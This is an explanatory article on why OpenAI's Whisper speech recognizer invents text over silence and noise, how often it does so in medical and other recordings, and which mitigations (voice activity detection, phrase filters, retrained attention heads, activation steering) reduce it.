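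Failures are probably not independent. The blog reader who questioned the harm categories also suggested that failures would cluster, leaving most interviews clean and a few with many errors. If 14% of consultations had background noise that made 10% of their clips fail, and the rest had no failures, the average rate per clip would still be 1.4%. But only about 14% of consultations would contain fabricated text, with an average of nine fabrications in each.

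A hospital would have about 1,260 false passages in every thousand consultations whether or not those passages cluster in certain transcripts. If they do, a reader is much more likely to notice that a transcript is bad. The same clips tended to fail twice, which suggests some clustering, but the paper does not report how many of the 437 speakers the 187 clips came from.

These calculations also apply a rate from research interviews, many of them with people who have aphasia, to medical visits. They show how quickly a small rate per clip adds up over a longer recording, but they do not estimate how many medical transcripts contained fabricated text in 2023 or how many do now.

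### The developers' counts

*OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), Fortune's version of an AP investigation, reports how often three people who worked with Whisper found fabricated text. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found it in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he began trying to improve the model. A machine learning engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts. A developer found it in nearly every one of the 26,000 transcripts he had made.

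The length of the recordings could explain most of the gap between these counts and the 1.4%. An hour-long meeting contains 360 ten-second clips. If failures are independent, a rate of 0.45% per clip would put fabricated text in 80% of such meetings, and a rate of 0.2% would put it in about half. If the Michigan researcher's meetings lasted around an hour, his figure could reflect a lower rate of fabrication per clip than the one in *Careless Whisper*. The report does not give the length of the meetings or of the 26,000 transcripts. It is also unclear whether "half of the hours" means half of the transcripts or half of the one-hour stretches within them.

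Selection may also have raised the counts, because the reporters were investigating fabricated text and interviewed people who had come across it. A developer whose transcripts contained none would have had less reason to examine them closely or speak to a journalist. The report also does not explain how the three defined a fabrication, and the definition can change a count considerably.

Liberman regretted that the report did not name the people behind these figures, since no one can check them without names or published methods. The counts are useful evidence that working engineers often met the problem in long recordings, but they should not be averaged with the study's rate or ranked against it. The news report and the study are also not fully independent, because Hilke Schellmann co-wrote both.

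### Newer counts on meetings, earnings calls and uncut audio

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), a single-author preprint published in September, reports hallucination counts for Whisper large-v3 on several kinds of real recordings. Zolkepli, who works for the Malaysian company Scicom, ran 8,000 clips from each collection through the model. A program flagged transcripts that repeated something at least six times in a row or contained words where voice activity detection found no speech.

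Other researchers had already tested the same version of Whisper on two of these collections, and their results are very different:

| Recordings | Who counted | How they counted | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings (AMI) | Atwany and colleagues | A language model compared each transcript with the correct text | 10.1% |
| Meetings (AMI) | Zolkepli | A program looked for loops and for words where nobody spoke | 2.94% |
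| Earnings calls (Earnings-22) | Barański and colleagues | People listened to clips on which seven models disagreed | 23.8% |
| Earnings calls (Earnings-22) | Zolkepli | A program looked for loops and for words where nobody spoke | 0.39% |

The figures for earnings calls differ by a factor of about 60, mainly because the studies chose their clips differently. Barański and colleagues picked the recordings most likely to cause errors, and they warn that their rates do not describe ordinary use. Large-v3 fabricated text for 858 of the clips they checked, which is about 1.5% of the 57,390 clips in the whole collection, so the overall rate is at least that high.

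That minimum is nearly four times Zolkepli's figure, so his program must miss many fabrications. It would probably miss an invented sentence at the end of real speech, the most common pattern in Koenecke and colleagues' examples. But many of the inventions that Barański and colleagues' listeners marked were only a word or two long, such as "okay" or "thank you". The researchers used a language model to grade severity, and it rated more than a quarter of large-v3's inventions as seriously distorting the meaning.

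Manual checking also found a much higher rate of fabrication in parliamentary speech, although for different models. Zolkepli's program flagged 0.05% of clips from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports a manual check of 1,950 outputs that newer speech systems, built around language models, produced from the English and German parts of that collection. The checkers found fluent fabricated content in 142 outputs (7.3%).

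Zolkepli's most useful result for medical and official records is that trimming a recording to its speech can remove most of the places where Whisper would invent text. His program flagged 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube audio trimmed to the parts where people speak, and 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but is not trimmed to speech. Trimming is not the only difference between the two, since AudioSet is a collection of everyday sounds and many of its clips contain no speech.

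Koenecke and colleagues cut their interviews into sentences before transcribing them, so their 1.4% may be too low for a continuous recording. A scribe's microphone stays on while the doctor examines the patient, washes her hands or types. File length also seems to matter. In experiments that added non-speech sounds to recordings of speech, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found a noticeable rise in Whisper's fabrication rate once a file exceeded 30 seconds. However, 1.4% could be too high for a commercial product, because a vendor can remove silent stretches before transcription.

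The version of Whisper makes a difference as well. Large-v3 generally fabricated less than its predecessor, large-v2, on the same recordings:

| Recordings | Study | Large-v2 | Large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls, difficult clips | Barański and colleagues | 43.8% | 23.8% |
| Meetings | Atwany and colleagues | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| Mock medical consultations | Atwany and colleagues | 6.9% | 4.5% |
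| US Supreme Court speech | Atwany and colleagues | 15.5% | 15.4% |

The court recordings are the exception, with almost no improvement between the two versions. Large-v3 is still widely used. Zolkepli put its downloads from Hugging Face at about 4.6 million a month in 2026, slightly more than AP reported for a recent version of Whisper in October 2024.

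## Why silence and noise can produce sentences

Whisper predicts a transcript piece by piece from the sound and the text it has already written. When the sound contains no speech, the earlier text and the patterns learned in training largely determine what comes next. Experiments clearly show that noise and silence can make Whisper write words. It is less certain why it writes those particular words, or what effect the short pauses in ordinary conversation have.

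### How the decoder chooses each word

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, describes a model that takes in 30 seconds of audio at a time. The software around the model works through a longer recording in successive windows and pads a shorter one, so a ten-second clip reaches the model with 20 blank seconds attached.

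The software turns each window into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. The encoder then converts the chart into 1,500 sets of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds. It does this whether the window contains speech, a running tap or silence.

The decoder, the part of the model that writes the text, works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability:

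p(next token | audio, text so far)

The vertical bar means "given". The software normally takes the most probable token, adds it to the text and repeats until the decoder produces an end-of-transcript marker. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". It predicts the next word much as a chatbot does, but also uses the recording.

Suppose a patient says "I take one tablet a day". After "one tablet a", the text alone makes "day" likely and leaves "week" and "night" possible, and the sound identifies which word the patient said. In a silent window, nothing in the audio favours one word over another, but the decoder's probabilities must still add up to 100%. The correct output is nothing. If the decoder writes a word instead, it uses that word to help predict the next one. For example, after "Thanks for", it can easily predict "watching" whatever the microphone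 picked up.

When OpenAI released Whisper, it warned in the description published with the code that transcripts could include words nobody had spoken (OpenAI, 2022). It offered much the same explanation, hypothesising that this happens because the model combines predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. Radford and colleagues also reported cases of "complete hallucination", in which the transcript had nothing to do with the recording. Larger models confused similar-sounding words less often, but hallucinations were more persistent.

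The decoder's knowledge of language probably also helps Whisper with noisy speech, because the decoder can fill in likely words where noise covers the sounds. Radford and colleagues added pub noise to recordings of people reading aloud. Once the noise was loud enough, Whisper made fewer errors than any of the 14 models they compared it with. They suspected the decoder was partly responsible but had not separated its contribution from the encoder's. If they are right, a weaker decoder would invent less text but also transcribe speech in a noisy clinic less accurately.

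### What video captions may have taught Whisper

OpenAI trained Whisper on audio and transcripts from the internet. It cut the audio into 30-second pieces and paired each piece with whatever part of the transcript fell within that time. Nobody checked that every transcript matched the speech.

An online video can end with music after the speaker has finished, while its caption file still contains "Thanks for watching" or a credit for the subtitlers. Training on this pair of audio and text teaches the model to produce a sentence that nobody is speaking. With enough such pairs, a closing phrase becomes a likely response to audio without speech.

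OpenAI tried to clean the data by removing transcripts that looked machine-made and inspecting large sources with high error rates by hand. Radford and colleagues report that this inspection found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. OpenAI removed poor sources, but this method could easily miss a stray credit in an otherwise good caption file. OpenAI also included audio segments without speech, at a reduced rate, and trained the model to produce a "no speech" marker for them. Whisper's training data therefore contained correct responses to silence and, presumably, some incorrect ones.

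The best evidence that training on captions can cause Whisper to invent text comes from a fault that OpenAI fixed. Early versions added plausible but nearly always wrong speaker names. Many training transcripts included speakers' names, which the model could rarely infer from 30 seconds of audio. OpenAI briefly trained the models further on transcripts without speaker names, and the invented names disappeared.

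The evidence about closing phrases is circumstantial but supports the same conclusion. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects reports from Whisper users working in other languages. In Arabic, Whisper transcribed complete silence as a credit to a translator called Nancy Qunqar. A German user got a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF, and a Romanian user's transcripts ended with a reminder to like and subscribe. A model that simply defaulted to common words would be unlikely to name a particular translator.

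Outsiders cannot check the captions because OpenAI published the model but not its training data. A proper test would be to retrain the model on data without the closing phrases and see whether it stopped writing them.

Large-v3, the version used in most of the experiments below, was trained on 1 million hours of loosely labelled audio and 4 million hours of audio transcribed by large-v2, according to OpenAI. Any invented sentences in those transcripts could have become training examples for the newer model. Even so, large-v3 generally fabricated less than large-v2 in the comparisons described earlier.

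### How an invented sentence passes the checks

Whisper's public code contains several checks on each window. These are the original defaults, which later versions kept:

| Measure | Condition | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | Below −1 | Tries the window again |
| Compression ratio | Above 2.4 | Tries the window again |
| No-speech probability | Above 0.6, with an average log probability below −1 | Treats the window as silent and writes nothing |

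The average log probability measures how confident the model was in the tokens it wrote. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token, since e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. The weakness of this check is that a stock phrase can score well without any support from the audio. Suppose that in a silent window "Thanks" gets a probability of 20%, more than any other token. "For" then gets 90%, and "watching" and the end of the text get 95% each. The numbers are made up, but the calculation follows the same principle as Whisper's:

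(ln 0.20 + ln 0.90 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.95) ÷ 4 ≈ −0.45

Only the first word was uncertain, so the sentence passes easily. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the reference page for its online service, gives a sample result in which an ordinary spoken sentence about a beach scores −0.29. The invented phrase would have a similar score.

The compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after a standard program compresses it. Repeated text shrinks a lot, so the ratio is good at catching loops, but it misses a single fluent, invented sentence because that sentence contains little repetition.

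Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability could not reliably identify silent windows by itself. The code therefore skips a window only when that probability is high and the model also had low confidence in the text it wrote. If the no-speech probability is 0.99 but the text has a confidence score of −0.45, the text stays in the transcript. The code also keeps or skips each window as a whole, so if a patient speaks for ten seconds and then sits silently for twenty, this check cannot discard only the silent part.

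Invented text that gets through can affect later text because, by default, the software gives the decoder the text of earlier windows. This helps it spell names consistently and resolve unclear words. Radford and colleagues found that it lowered the average word error rate across seven collections of long recordings from 10.2% to 10.0%, but raised the rate on clips from a late-night comedy show from 4.61% to 6.16%. Documentation on Mintlify, a site for software manuals, warns that carrying text over can leave the model stuck repeating itself. The same page describes a newer option, off by default, that skips long silences around suspected inventions.

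OpenAI's code also blocks most brackets and musical notes, to stop the model from writing unspoken captions such as a speaker's name in brackets. This may also prevent harmless labels such as "[typing]", leaving the decoder to output either ordinary words or nothing. None of the experiments here tests whether that makes invented sentences more likely.

### Why a temperature of 0 can still give different results

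When a window fails one of the first two checks, the software transcribes it again at a higher temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At 0, it always follows the model's highest-scoring choice. Above 0, it picks tokens at random, favoring the more probable ones. The public code starts at 0 and raises the temperature in steps of 0.2 until the text passes or the temperature reaches 1. It keeps the attempt at 1 even if it fails, unless the no-speech check removes it. If the temperature was above 0.5, the software does not carry the text into the next window.

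A user who sets the temperature to 0 may therefore still get different results from repeated runs. According to OpenAI, the online service can raise the temperature automatically even at that setting. The original command-line program also retries at higher temperatures by default. But a developer who calls the code from Python with the single value 0 gets only one attempt.

Retries could explain why Koenecke and colleagues got different invented text from the same clip in two runs, while the words that matched the audio stayed the same. If clear speech gives the correct word a probability of 99%, a retry that draws words at random will nearly always pick it. If silence leaves ten words equally likely, each has a one in ten chance, and a different first word leads to a different sentence. This explanation is unproven, but researchers could test it by rerunning clips that still fail, since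 the online service can report the temperature used for each segment.

Turning the retries off also causes problems. GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback* describes a test of four sizes of Whisper on a news broadcast. With retries off, the results became consistent, but repeated text replaced more than half of the broadcast. Whisper's creators had explained that a retry makes a loop less likely but is also less likely to be correct. Retries can therefore replace an obvious error with a more believable one.

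OpenAI has since changed the retry rule. In the original code, a silent window with a low-confidence first attempt was retried, and any of the retries might score well enough to stay in the transcript. OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* stopped retries for windows that the model marked as silent. Its stated purpose was to avoid unnecessary computation, but it should also have given invented text fewer chances to enter the transcript. However, it also stopped retries when the first attempt was repetitive text with a high confidence score, so that text stayed in the transcript until OpenAI's *Bugfix* corrected the problem.

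### What Whisper wrote for 301,317 recordings without speech

The largest direct test of Whisper on audio without speech is *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, published in January 2025 by Mateusz Barański and colleagues at AGH University of Krakow. They took recordings of everyday sounds from four public collections and removed every file whose labels mentioned speech, other human voices or singing. They also removed all music, because the labels did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. They then added 9,301 files of artificial noise and silence, each between 0.1 and 30 seconds long, to the remaining 292,016 recordings.

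The researchers ran all 301,317 files through Whisper large-v3 with the language set to English and the temperature fixed at 0. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 121,378 of them (40.3%). This happened without retries, so fabrication does not require random sampling.

A few phrases made up much of the output. This table gives the five most common ones, along with a rarer subtitle credit:

| Text | Share of all fabricated outputs |
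|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.76% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.32% |
| "so" | 3.80% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.58% |
| "the" | 2.50% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.46% |

The ten most common outputs accounted for just over half of the total, and "thanks for watching" appeared about 12,500 times. An ordinary software bug, such as a memory fault, is unlikely to produce the same phrases so often, although a reader of Language Log had suggested a bug as the cause of the rambling passages in the 2024 study.

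The phrases also support the caption explanation, but only for part of the output. The three video phrases in the table make up 13% of it. "Thank you" could come from the end of a video or from almost any conversation. Nearly 40,000 outputs, a third of the total, appeared only once. Captions repeated many times in the training data cannot easily explain these. OpenAI's hypothesis of next-word prediction explains them better, but the experiment did not test it.

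The 40.3% figure mostly reflects noise, because only about 300 of the files were silent, too few to affect it. The figure could be slightly too high. Labels can miss a voice in the background, and "meow", which made up 0.48% of the outputs, may sometimes have described a cat in the recording.

The type of sound had only a modest effect on how often Whisper produced text. In a separate set of 8,272 ten-second files, the share that produced text ranged from 31% for background and environmental sounds to 49% for sounds with no clear source. Animal noises led to more loops, often of words such as "woof". Cutting or extending a recording usually changed what Whisper wrote, so a particular sound did not reliably lead to a particular sentence.

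### Clip length, and sounds added to real speech

To study the effect of length, the researchers cut or repeated 200 recordings to last between 1 and 30 seconds. In another experiment, they took 80 clips of real speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly, averaging about ten seconds each, and added sounds of 1 to 30 seconds before them, after them or on both sides. The different combinations produced 416,000 files.

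| Length of the sound | Sound alone: files that produced text | Sound next to speech: files with detected fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 44.5% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. When there was no speech, the researchers counted any words as fabricated. When there was speech, they counted only loops and phrases from a list of known inventions, so they missed sentences that Whisper had newly invented. The 200 recordings were also unusually likely to produce text, and 70.5% of them did so at their original length.

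Still, a second of noise alone produced text about half the time, but next to a spoken sentence it hardly ever caused a detectable error. That difference is too large to be explained by how errors were counted. One possible reason is that the speech gives the decoder something to transcribe and a natural place to stop.

The effect of length is harder to explain for files without speech. Blank padding might account for the high rate of fabricated text at one second, but a 30-second file has no padding and its rate was even higher. The rate was low at ten seconds, but files of that length produced text 31% to 49% of the time in the test of sound types, so ten seconds is not a safe length. When speech was present, the rate rose with the length of the added sound.

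Silence had nearly as strong an effect as noise. When the researchers replaced the added sounds with digital silence, they detected fabrication in 17.1% of files, compared with 21.1% for noise. Silence mainly produced phrases from the list, whereas noise mainly produced loops.

Beam search, one of OpenAI's own safeguards, increased detected fabrication in these tests. It keeps several candidate transcripts and chooses the most probable one, and Radford and colleagues recommended it partly to reduce loops. Detected fabrication appeared in 19.5% of files with one candidate and 28.2% with five. Loops affected about 15% of files in both cases, but the share containing listed phrases rose from about 5% to 15%. A likely reason is that stock phrases are very probable text, so a wider search finds them more often.

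These results cover long stretches of sound or silence before and after speech. None of the experiments put the gap in the middle of a sentence, so they do not show what happens when a speaker hesitates there. The best evidence on such pauses is still the weak link between pauses and fabricated text in Koenecke and colleagues' interviews. The two findings are compatible, because a pause of a second or two may have little effect even if half a minute of typing noise has a large one. For a medical scribe, a quiet physical examination would then be a bigger risk than a hesitant patient.

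### A filter made from the recurring phrases

Whisper invents the same phrases repeatedly, so the Kraków researchers could build a filter from them, which they called a "bag of hallucinations". They selected phrases that appeared more than four times in the tests on audio without speech and were rare in ordinary English, which they judged with a separate language model. The list includes "Thanks for watching" but not "Thank you", because people say "Thank you" so often that the filter would delete real uses. "Thank you" was the most common invention, a quarter of the total, and it still passes through the filter unless Whisper repeats it in a loop.

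The filter first removes loops and then deletes every phrase on the list. The researchers tested it on speech with new sounds added before or after it, and compared it with other treatments, including two programs for voice activity detection:

| Treatment | Files with detected fabrication | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's option for skipping silences, set to 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
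| WebRTC voice activity detection | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Loop removal and phrase filter | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero voice activity detection | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Silero, then loop removal and phrase filter | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The filter's score of 0.0% was almost guaranteed, because the researchers detected fabrication by looking for loops and listed phrases, which are exactly what the filter deletes. The word error rate is the fairer measure. It fell from 104.8% to 17.1% with the filter, compared with 6.5% when Silero removed the non-speech audio first. The researchers present the filter as a safeguard against the worst errors and say that none of these methods is a complete solution.

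In a clinic, the filter could safely delete a subtitle credit, since a doctor is unlikely to dictate one. It would miss an invented symptom or medicine that Whisper had never written before.

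## What reduces fabrication, and whether newer systems still do it

Besides filtering out known phrases, developers can remove non-speech audio before transcription, change how the model responds to it, or check the finished text against a second transcript. All of these methods can reduce fabricated text, but several also delete real speech.

### Removing the silence before transcription

Voice activity detection marks the speech in a recording, and other software can then discard the rest, leaving Whisper less silence to turn into text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* describes tests in Kraków in which the Silero detector removed nearly all of the detected fabrication.

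*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) tests WhisperX, a package that runs a voice activity detector before Whisper. On three collections of everyday sounds, WhisperX produced text for an average of 5.24% of clips, compared with 47% for Whisper large-v3 alone. It does not seem to lose accuracy on clear speech. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, it rejected none of the speech, and its word error rate on the clearer recordings was 2.67%, compared with 4.06% for Whisper alone.

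How well it works depends on the detector and on the sounds in the room. WebRTC, an alternative to Silero, removed less than half of the detected fabrication in the Kraków tests. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) report that Silero correctly classified only 61% of clips from ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. They warn that up to 40% of pure noise could reach the model in similar conditions. That figure may overstate the problem, because a false alarm lasting a fraction of a second counts as an error but may not produce any text.

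A detector also cannot remove noise that occurs while someone is talking. When the Kraków researchers played sounds over the speech as well as around it, the word error rate with Silero rose from 8.0% to 10.8%. They also tried a noise-removal program, but it did not reduce hallucinations. Other people's voices are even harder for a detector to exclude because they are speech too. In *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, researchers transcribed neuropsychological recordings with WhisperX and corrected the transcripts by hand. They still found occasional repeated phrases, as well as words that Whisper had supposedly detected in background chatter.

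The main risk is losing quiet speech. A detector that treats a mumbled answer as silence removes it before transcription, and the transcript shows no gap. WhisperX's perfect record on audiobooks does not show how often this would happen with a patient sitting two metres from a phone.

Developers can reduce the risk by cutting less of the audio. *Large language model analysis of real-world phone calls*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease or a sleep disorder that can precede it, removed only silences longer than five seconds. It then deleted any phrase of three or more words that appeared at least four times in a row. The five-second limit protects short, hesitant answers but leaves the pauses around them in the audio.

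### Retraining three parts of the decoder

Each layer of Whisper's decoder has 20 attention heads, components that control how much each earlier piece of text affects the next one. Wang and colleagues suspected that a few of these heads caused most of the fabrication. To test this, they switched off one head at a time and ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 city sounds of up to four seconds each.

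Switching off attention heads 1, 6 and 11 reduced the share of clips for which Whisper produced text from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clear LibriSpeech recordings from 2.12% to 3.57%. Switching off a fourth head made both figures worse.

The researchers therefore switched the heads back on and trained only those three, using 105 hours of noise and music paired with blank transcripts. After five passes, the model wrote text for 15.51% of the clips, and its word error rate was 2.19%. Outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91, or about 1% of all clips.

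This large gain came with a very small loss of accuracy, but it depended on changing very little of the model. When the team trained the whole decoder on the same blank transcripts, it wrote text for only 0.01% of the noise clips, but its word error rate on speech reached 100%, the same as a model that writes nothing. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala note that no public copy of the repaired model exists, so outsiders have not been able to repeat the test on it.

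### Changing the model's internal numbers as it runs

Two methods from 2026 leave Whisper's training alone and alter its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next during transcription.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the activations of Whisper's encoder into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier identified the features that best predicted fabricated text. Whenever Whisper ran, the researchers shifted ten of these features in the direction opposite to the one associated with fabrication, a technique called steering.

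For large-v3, steering cut the share of non-speech clips with fabricated text from 86.88% to 27.33%. Some clips had labels that mentioned speech, music or human sounds, so a little of that text may have been genuine transcription. Steering reduced accuracy on speech much more than retraining did. The word error rate on clear English rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, and on one Mandarin collection the share of wrong characters rose from 10.54% to 66.24%. A milder version that changed only one layer did nearly as well on noise (29.03%) and kept the English error rate at 2.38%, but it still got 39.27% of the Mandarin characters wrong. The researchers think the Mandarin errors rose because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech. In its present form, the method would be unusable in a clinic with Mandarin-speaking patients.

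Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala worked on the decoder instead. They compared its activations for noise clips that led to invented text with those for noise clips that correctly led to none. The comparison gave them a few directions along which the two groups differed most. Their method, called projection, removes the part of each activation that lies along those directions. For a single direction b, with a length of 1, the calculation is:

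new activation = h − α (h · b) b

Here h is the original activation, and h · b measures how far it points along b. If the strength α is 1, the subtraction removes the component along b. This raises Whisper's no-speech probability for noise, so the software discards more of the invented text.

Applying projection to every recording reduced the share of noise clips for which Whisper produced text from 31.31% to 2.44%, averaged across three model sizes. However, large-v3 then rejected 10.5% of clear audiobook clips as silence. A gated version applies projection only if Whisper already gives at least a small probability that nobody is speaking (5% for large-v3). With this version, Whisper produced text for an average of 3.74% of noise clips, and large-v3 rejected 2.86% of the clear clips.

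The researchers suggest that software could flag rejected segments for a person to check instead of deleting them, which would make the loss less serious. Even so, WhisperX looks like the better choice for a clinic on these results. With large-v3, gated projection produced text for 4.09% of noise clips, only about one percentage point less than WhisperX, and WhisperX rejected no audiobook clips.

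### Why the starting figures differ

All three groups tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, but they disagree about how badly it performed before any repair:

| Repair | Noise clips with text, before | After | Word error rate on clear speech, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads retrained | 99.97% | 15.51% | 2.12% | 2.19% |
| Steering in two layers | 95.98% | 19.88% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
| Gated projection | 76.08% | 2.74% | 4.06% | 6.17% |
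| Projection on every clip | 76.08% | 0.87% | 4.06% | 12.95% |

The groups used the same recordings, so their starting figures differ because of how each group ran the model and counted its output. Wang and colleagues counted any output, however short. Aparin and colleagues counted only clips that would pass Whisper's silence check. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe a stricter check that discards text based on the no-speech probability alone, which would explain at least part of their lower starting figure. Projection might therefore achieve less with Whisper's standard code, which can keep an invented phrase despite a high no-speech probability if the model is confident in the phrase.

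The measured rate also depends on whether punctuation counts as fabricated text. When Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 42 clips of quiet room noise, it produced words for 61.9% of them and some output, if only a full stop, for all 42. The Kraków researchers ignored outputs without letters or numbers and used a much wider mix of sounds and clip lengths, which helps explain why their rate was only 40.3%.

The before-and-after figures within one study are therefore more informative than a comparison between studies. The table does not show that gated projection is more than five times as effective as retraining.

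### Why success on noise may not help a hesitant patient

Researchers tested the three repairs inside the model for fabrication on clips without speech, and for accuracy mainly on recordings of people reading aloud. Neither kind of recording covers a patient who starts a sentence, stops for four seconds and starts again. But in the examples from the 2024 aphasia study, the invented sentence usually followed real words in the same clip.

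Gated projection would probably not switch on for such a clip, because a few clear words may be enough to keep Whisper's no-speech probability below the 5% threshold. That probability stays close to zero for most audiobook clips. Retraining the three heads might still help, since it changes the model for every recording, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on speech with long pauses.

A model that fabricates less text can also omit real speech, and the omissions may most affect people who hesitate or repeat themselves. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that its developers had trained partly on non-speech audio. It wrote words for 9.3% of noise clips, against 89.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. When he added two seconds of room noise before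 and after the short phrases, its recovery rate fell to 35.4%, while large-v3's barely changed. Zolkepli concludes that the model had learned to write less rather than to recognise silence.

Whisper often "corrects away" pauses, repetitions and wrong words that would help a doctor diagnose a speech disorder, according to *Artificial intelligence-based speech error detection to differentiate primary progressive aphasia variants*.

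Zolkepli's own repair is meant to avoid losing real speech. He trained large-v3 on noise paired with blank transcripts and on artificial voices saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so the model learned to tell when "thank you for watching" belonged in a transcript. He ran 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented words on real recordings without voices in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

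His best version wrote words for only one of the 42 quiet clips, down from 26, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. This is the strongest evidence that a model can invent less and still transcribe real speech. However, this version still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without voices, and it made more errors than the original across a test of 58 languages. The spoken phrases were also mostly synthetic, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a patient searching for a word.

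### Comparing two transcripts of the same recording

Koenecke and colleagues found fabricated text by transcribing each clip twice and comparing the results. Transcription software could do the same as a safeguard, marking any passage that differs between the two versions.

The method doubles the computation and misses any fabrication that appears in both runs. For example, Whisper can write "thank you" over the same silence both times. If a developer fixes the temperature at 0 and turns off retries, the two transcripts should be nearly identical, including any fabricated text.

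Comparing two different systems should catch more. None of the other services in the 2024 study invented comparable text for the clips on which Whisper had failed. Loops also seem specific to each model. Zolkepli tested Turbo, a smaller and faster version of Whisper, on recordings where large-v3 had looped, and Turbo looped on only 17.2% of them.

The two systems need to be unrelated, however. Whisper's large-v2, large-v3 and Turbo models all wrote words for nearly all of Zolkepli's 4,421 real recordings without voices, and often wrote the same stock phrases. Products with different names can also be related. Zolkepli points out that Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet models learned partly from transcripts written by Whisper. Nvidia filtered out the hallucinated ones, but he argues that this leaves a new model with too few examples of when to write nothing. Canary's developers did add non-speech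 audio to address this.

Comparing transcripts from two systems would trigger many false alarms because of ordinary mistakes. If each system gets 5% of words wrong, and they rarely make the same mistakes, they will disagree on nearly 200 words in a 2,000-word consultation. A scribe could flag only passages of several words that appear in one transcript but not the other. That would catch an invented sentence, but not an omission as short as the missing "null".

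A third option is to check suspicious text against the recording. The Kraków researchers used a separate speech model to line up each suspected phrase with the audio. If the sounds in the phrase match the audio poorly, or would have to be unnaturally short or long to fit, probably nobody said it. This check works only while the recording still exists.

### OpenAI's newer models and their competitors

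The clearest independent test of newer systems on medical language comes from dentistry. O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, read 200 treatment records aloud and ran about six hours of audio through ten systems. They included GPT-4o Transcribe, one of OpenAI's successors to Whisper, and two AI scribes, Heidi and DigitalTCO. The researchers looked for invented text by hand. These are the results for eight of the systems:

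| System | Transcripts with invented text (of 200) | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 57 | 11.0% |
| DigitalTCO | 1 | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 0 | 5.1% |
| Heidi | 0 | 5.4% |
| Speechmatics | 0 | 9.1% |
| Google Medical | 0 | 11.0% |
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 0 | 12.3% |
| Dragon Medical One | 0 | 24.1% |

Some of Whisper's fabrications were obvious, such as a request to subscribe to a channel. Others were plausible in a dental setting, including discussions of fillings that nobody had mentioned and false statements that a tooth was missing. Google's service made as many word errors as Whisper but produced no fabricated text, so poor accuracy in general cannot explain the fabrications.

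The researchers list this Whisper system among the online services they tested. OpenAI's late-2023 update to its own service fixed the problem in most of the ten-second clips from the aphasia study. If the researchers used that service, the update did not solve the problem for longer recordings.

The zeros are encouraging, but finding no failures in 200 transcripts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Each record took just under two minutes to read, so a fifteen-minute consultation is about eight times as long. At a 1.5% failure rate, about 12% of consultations would contain fabricated text if failures were independent. People reading prepared text also leave fewer gaps than a doctor examining a patient. Since vendors update their systems, the results may no longer describe the products on sale in late 2026.

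Even the best systems in this test made mistakes that changed the clinical meaning, such as writing "upper left canine" for the upper right one. These mistakes appeared in 2% of transcripts from an experimental setup in which the language model GPT-4o corrected GPT-4o Transcribe's text, and in 66% of transcripts from Dragon Medical One with background noise. The correction step cannot reliably remove invented text that reads fluently, because the correcting model receives only the text and cannot check it against the audio.

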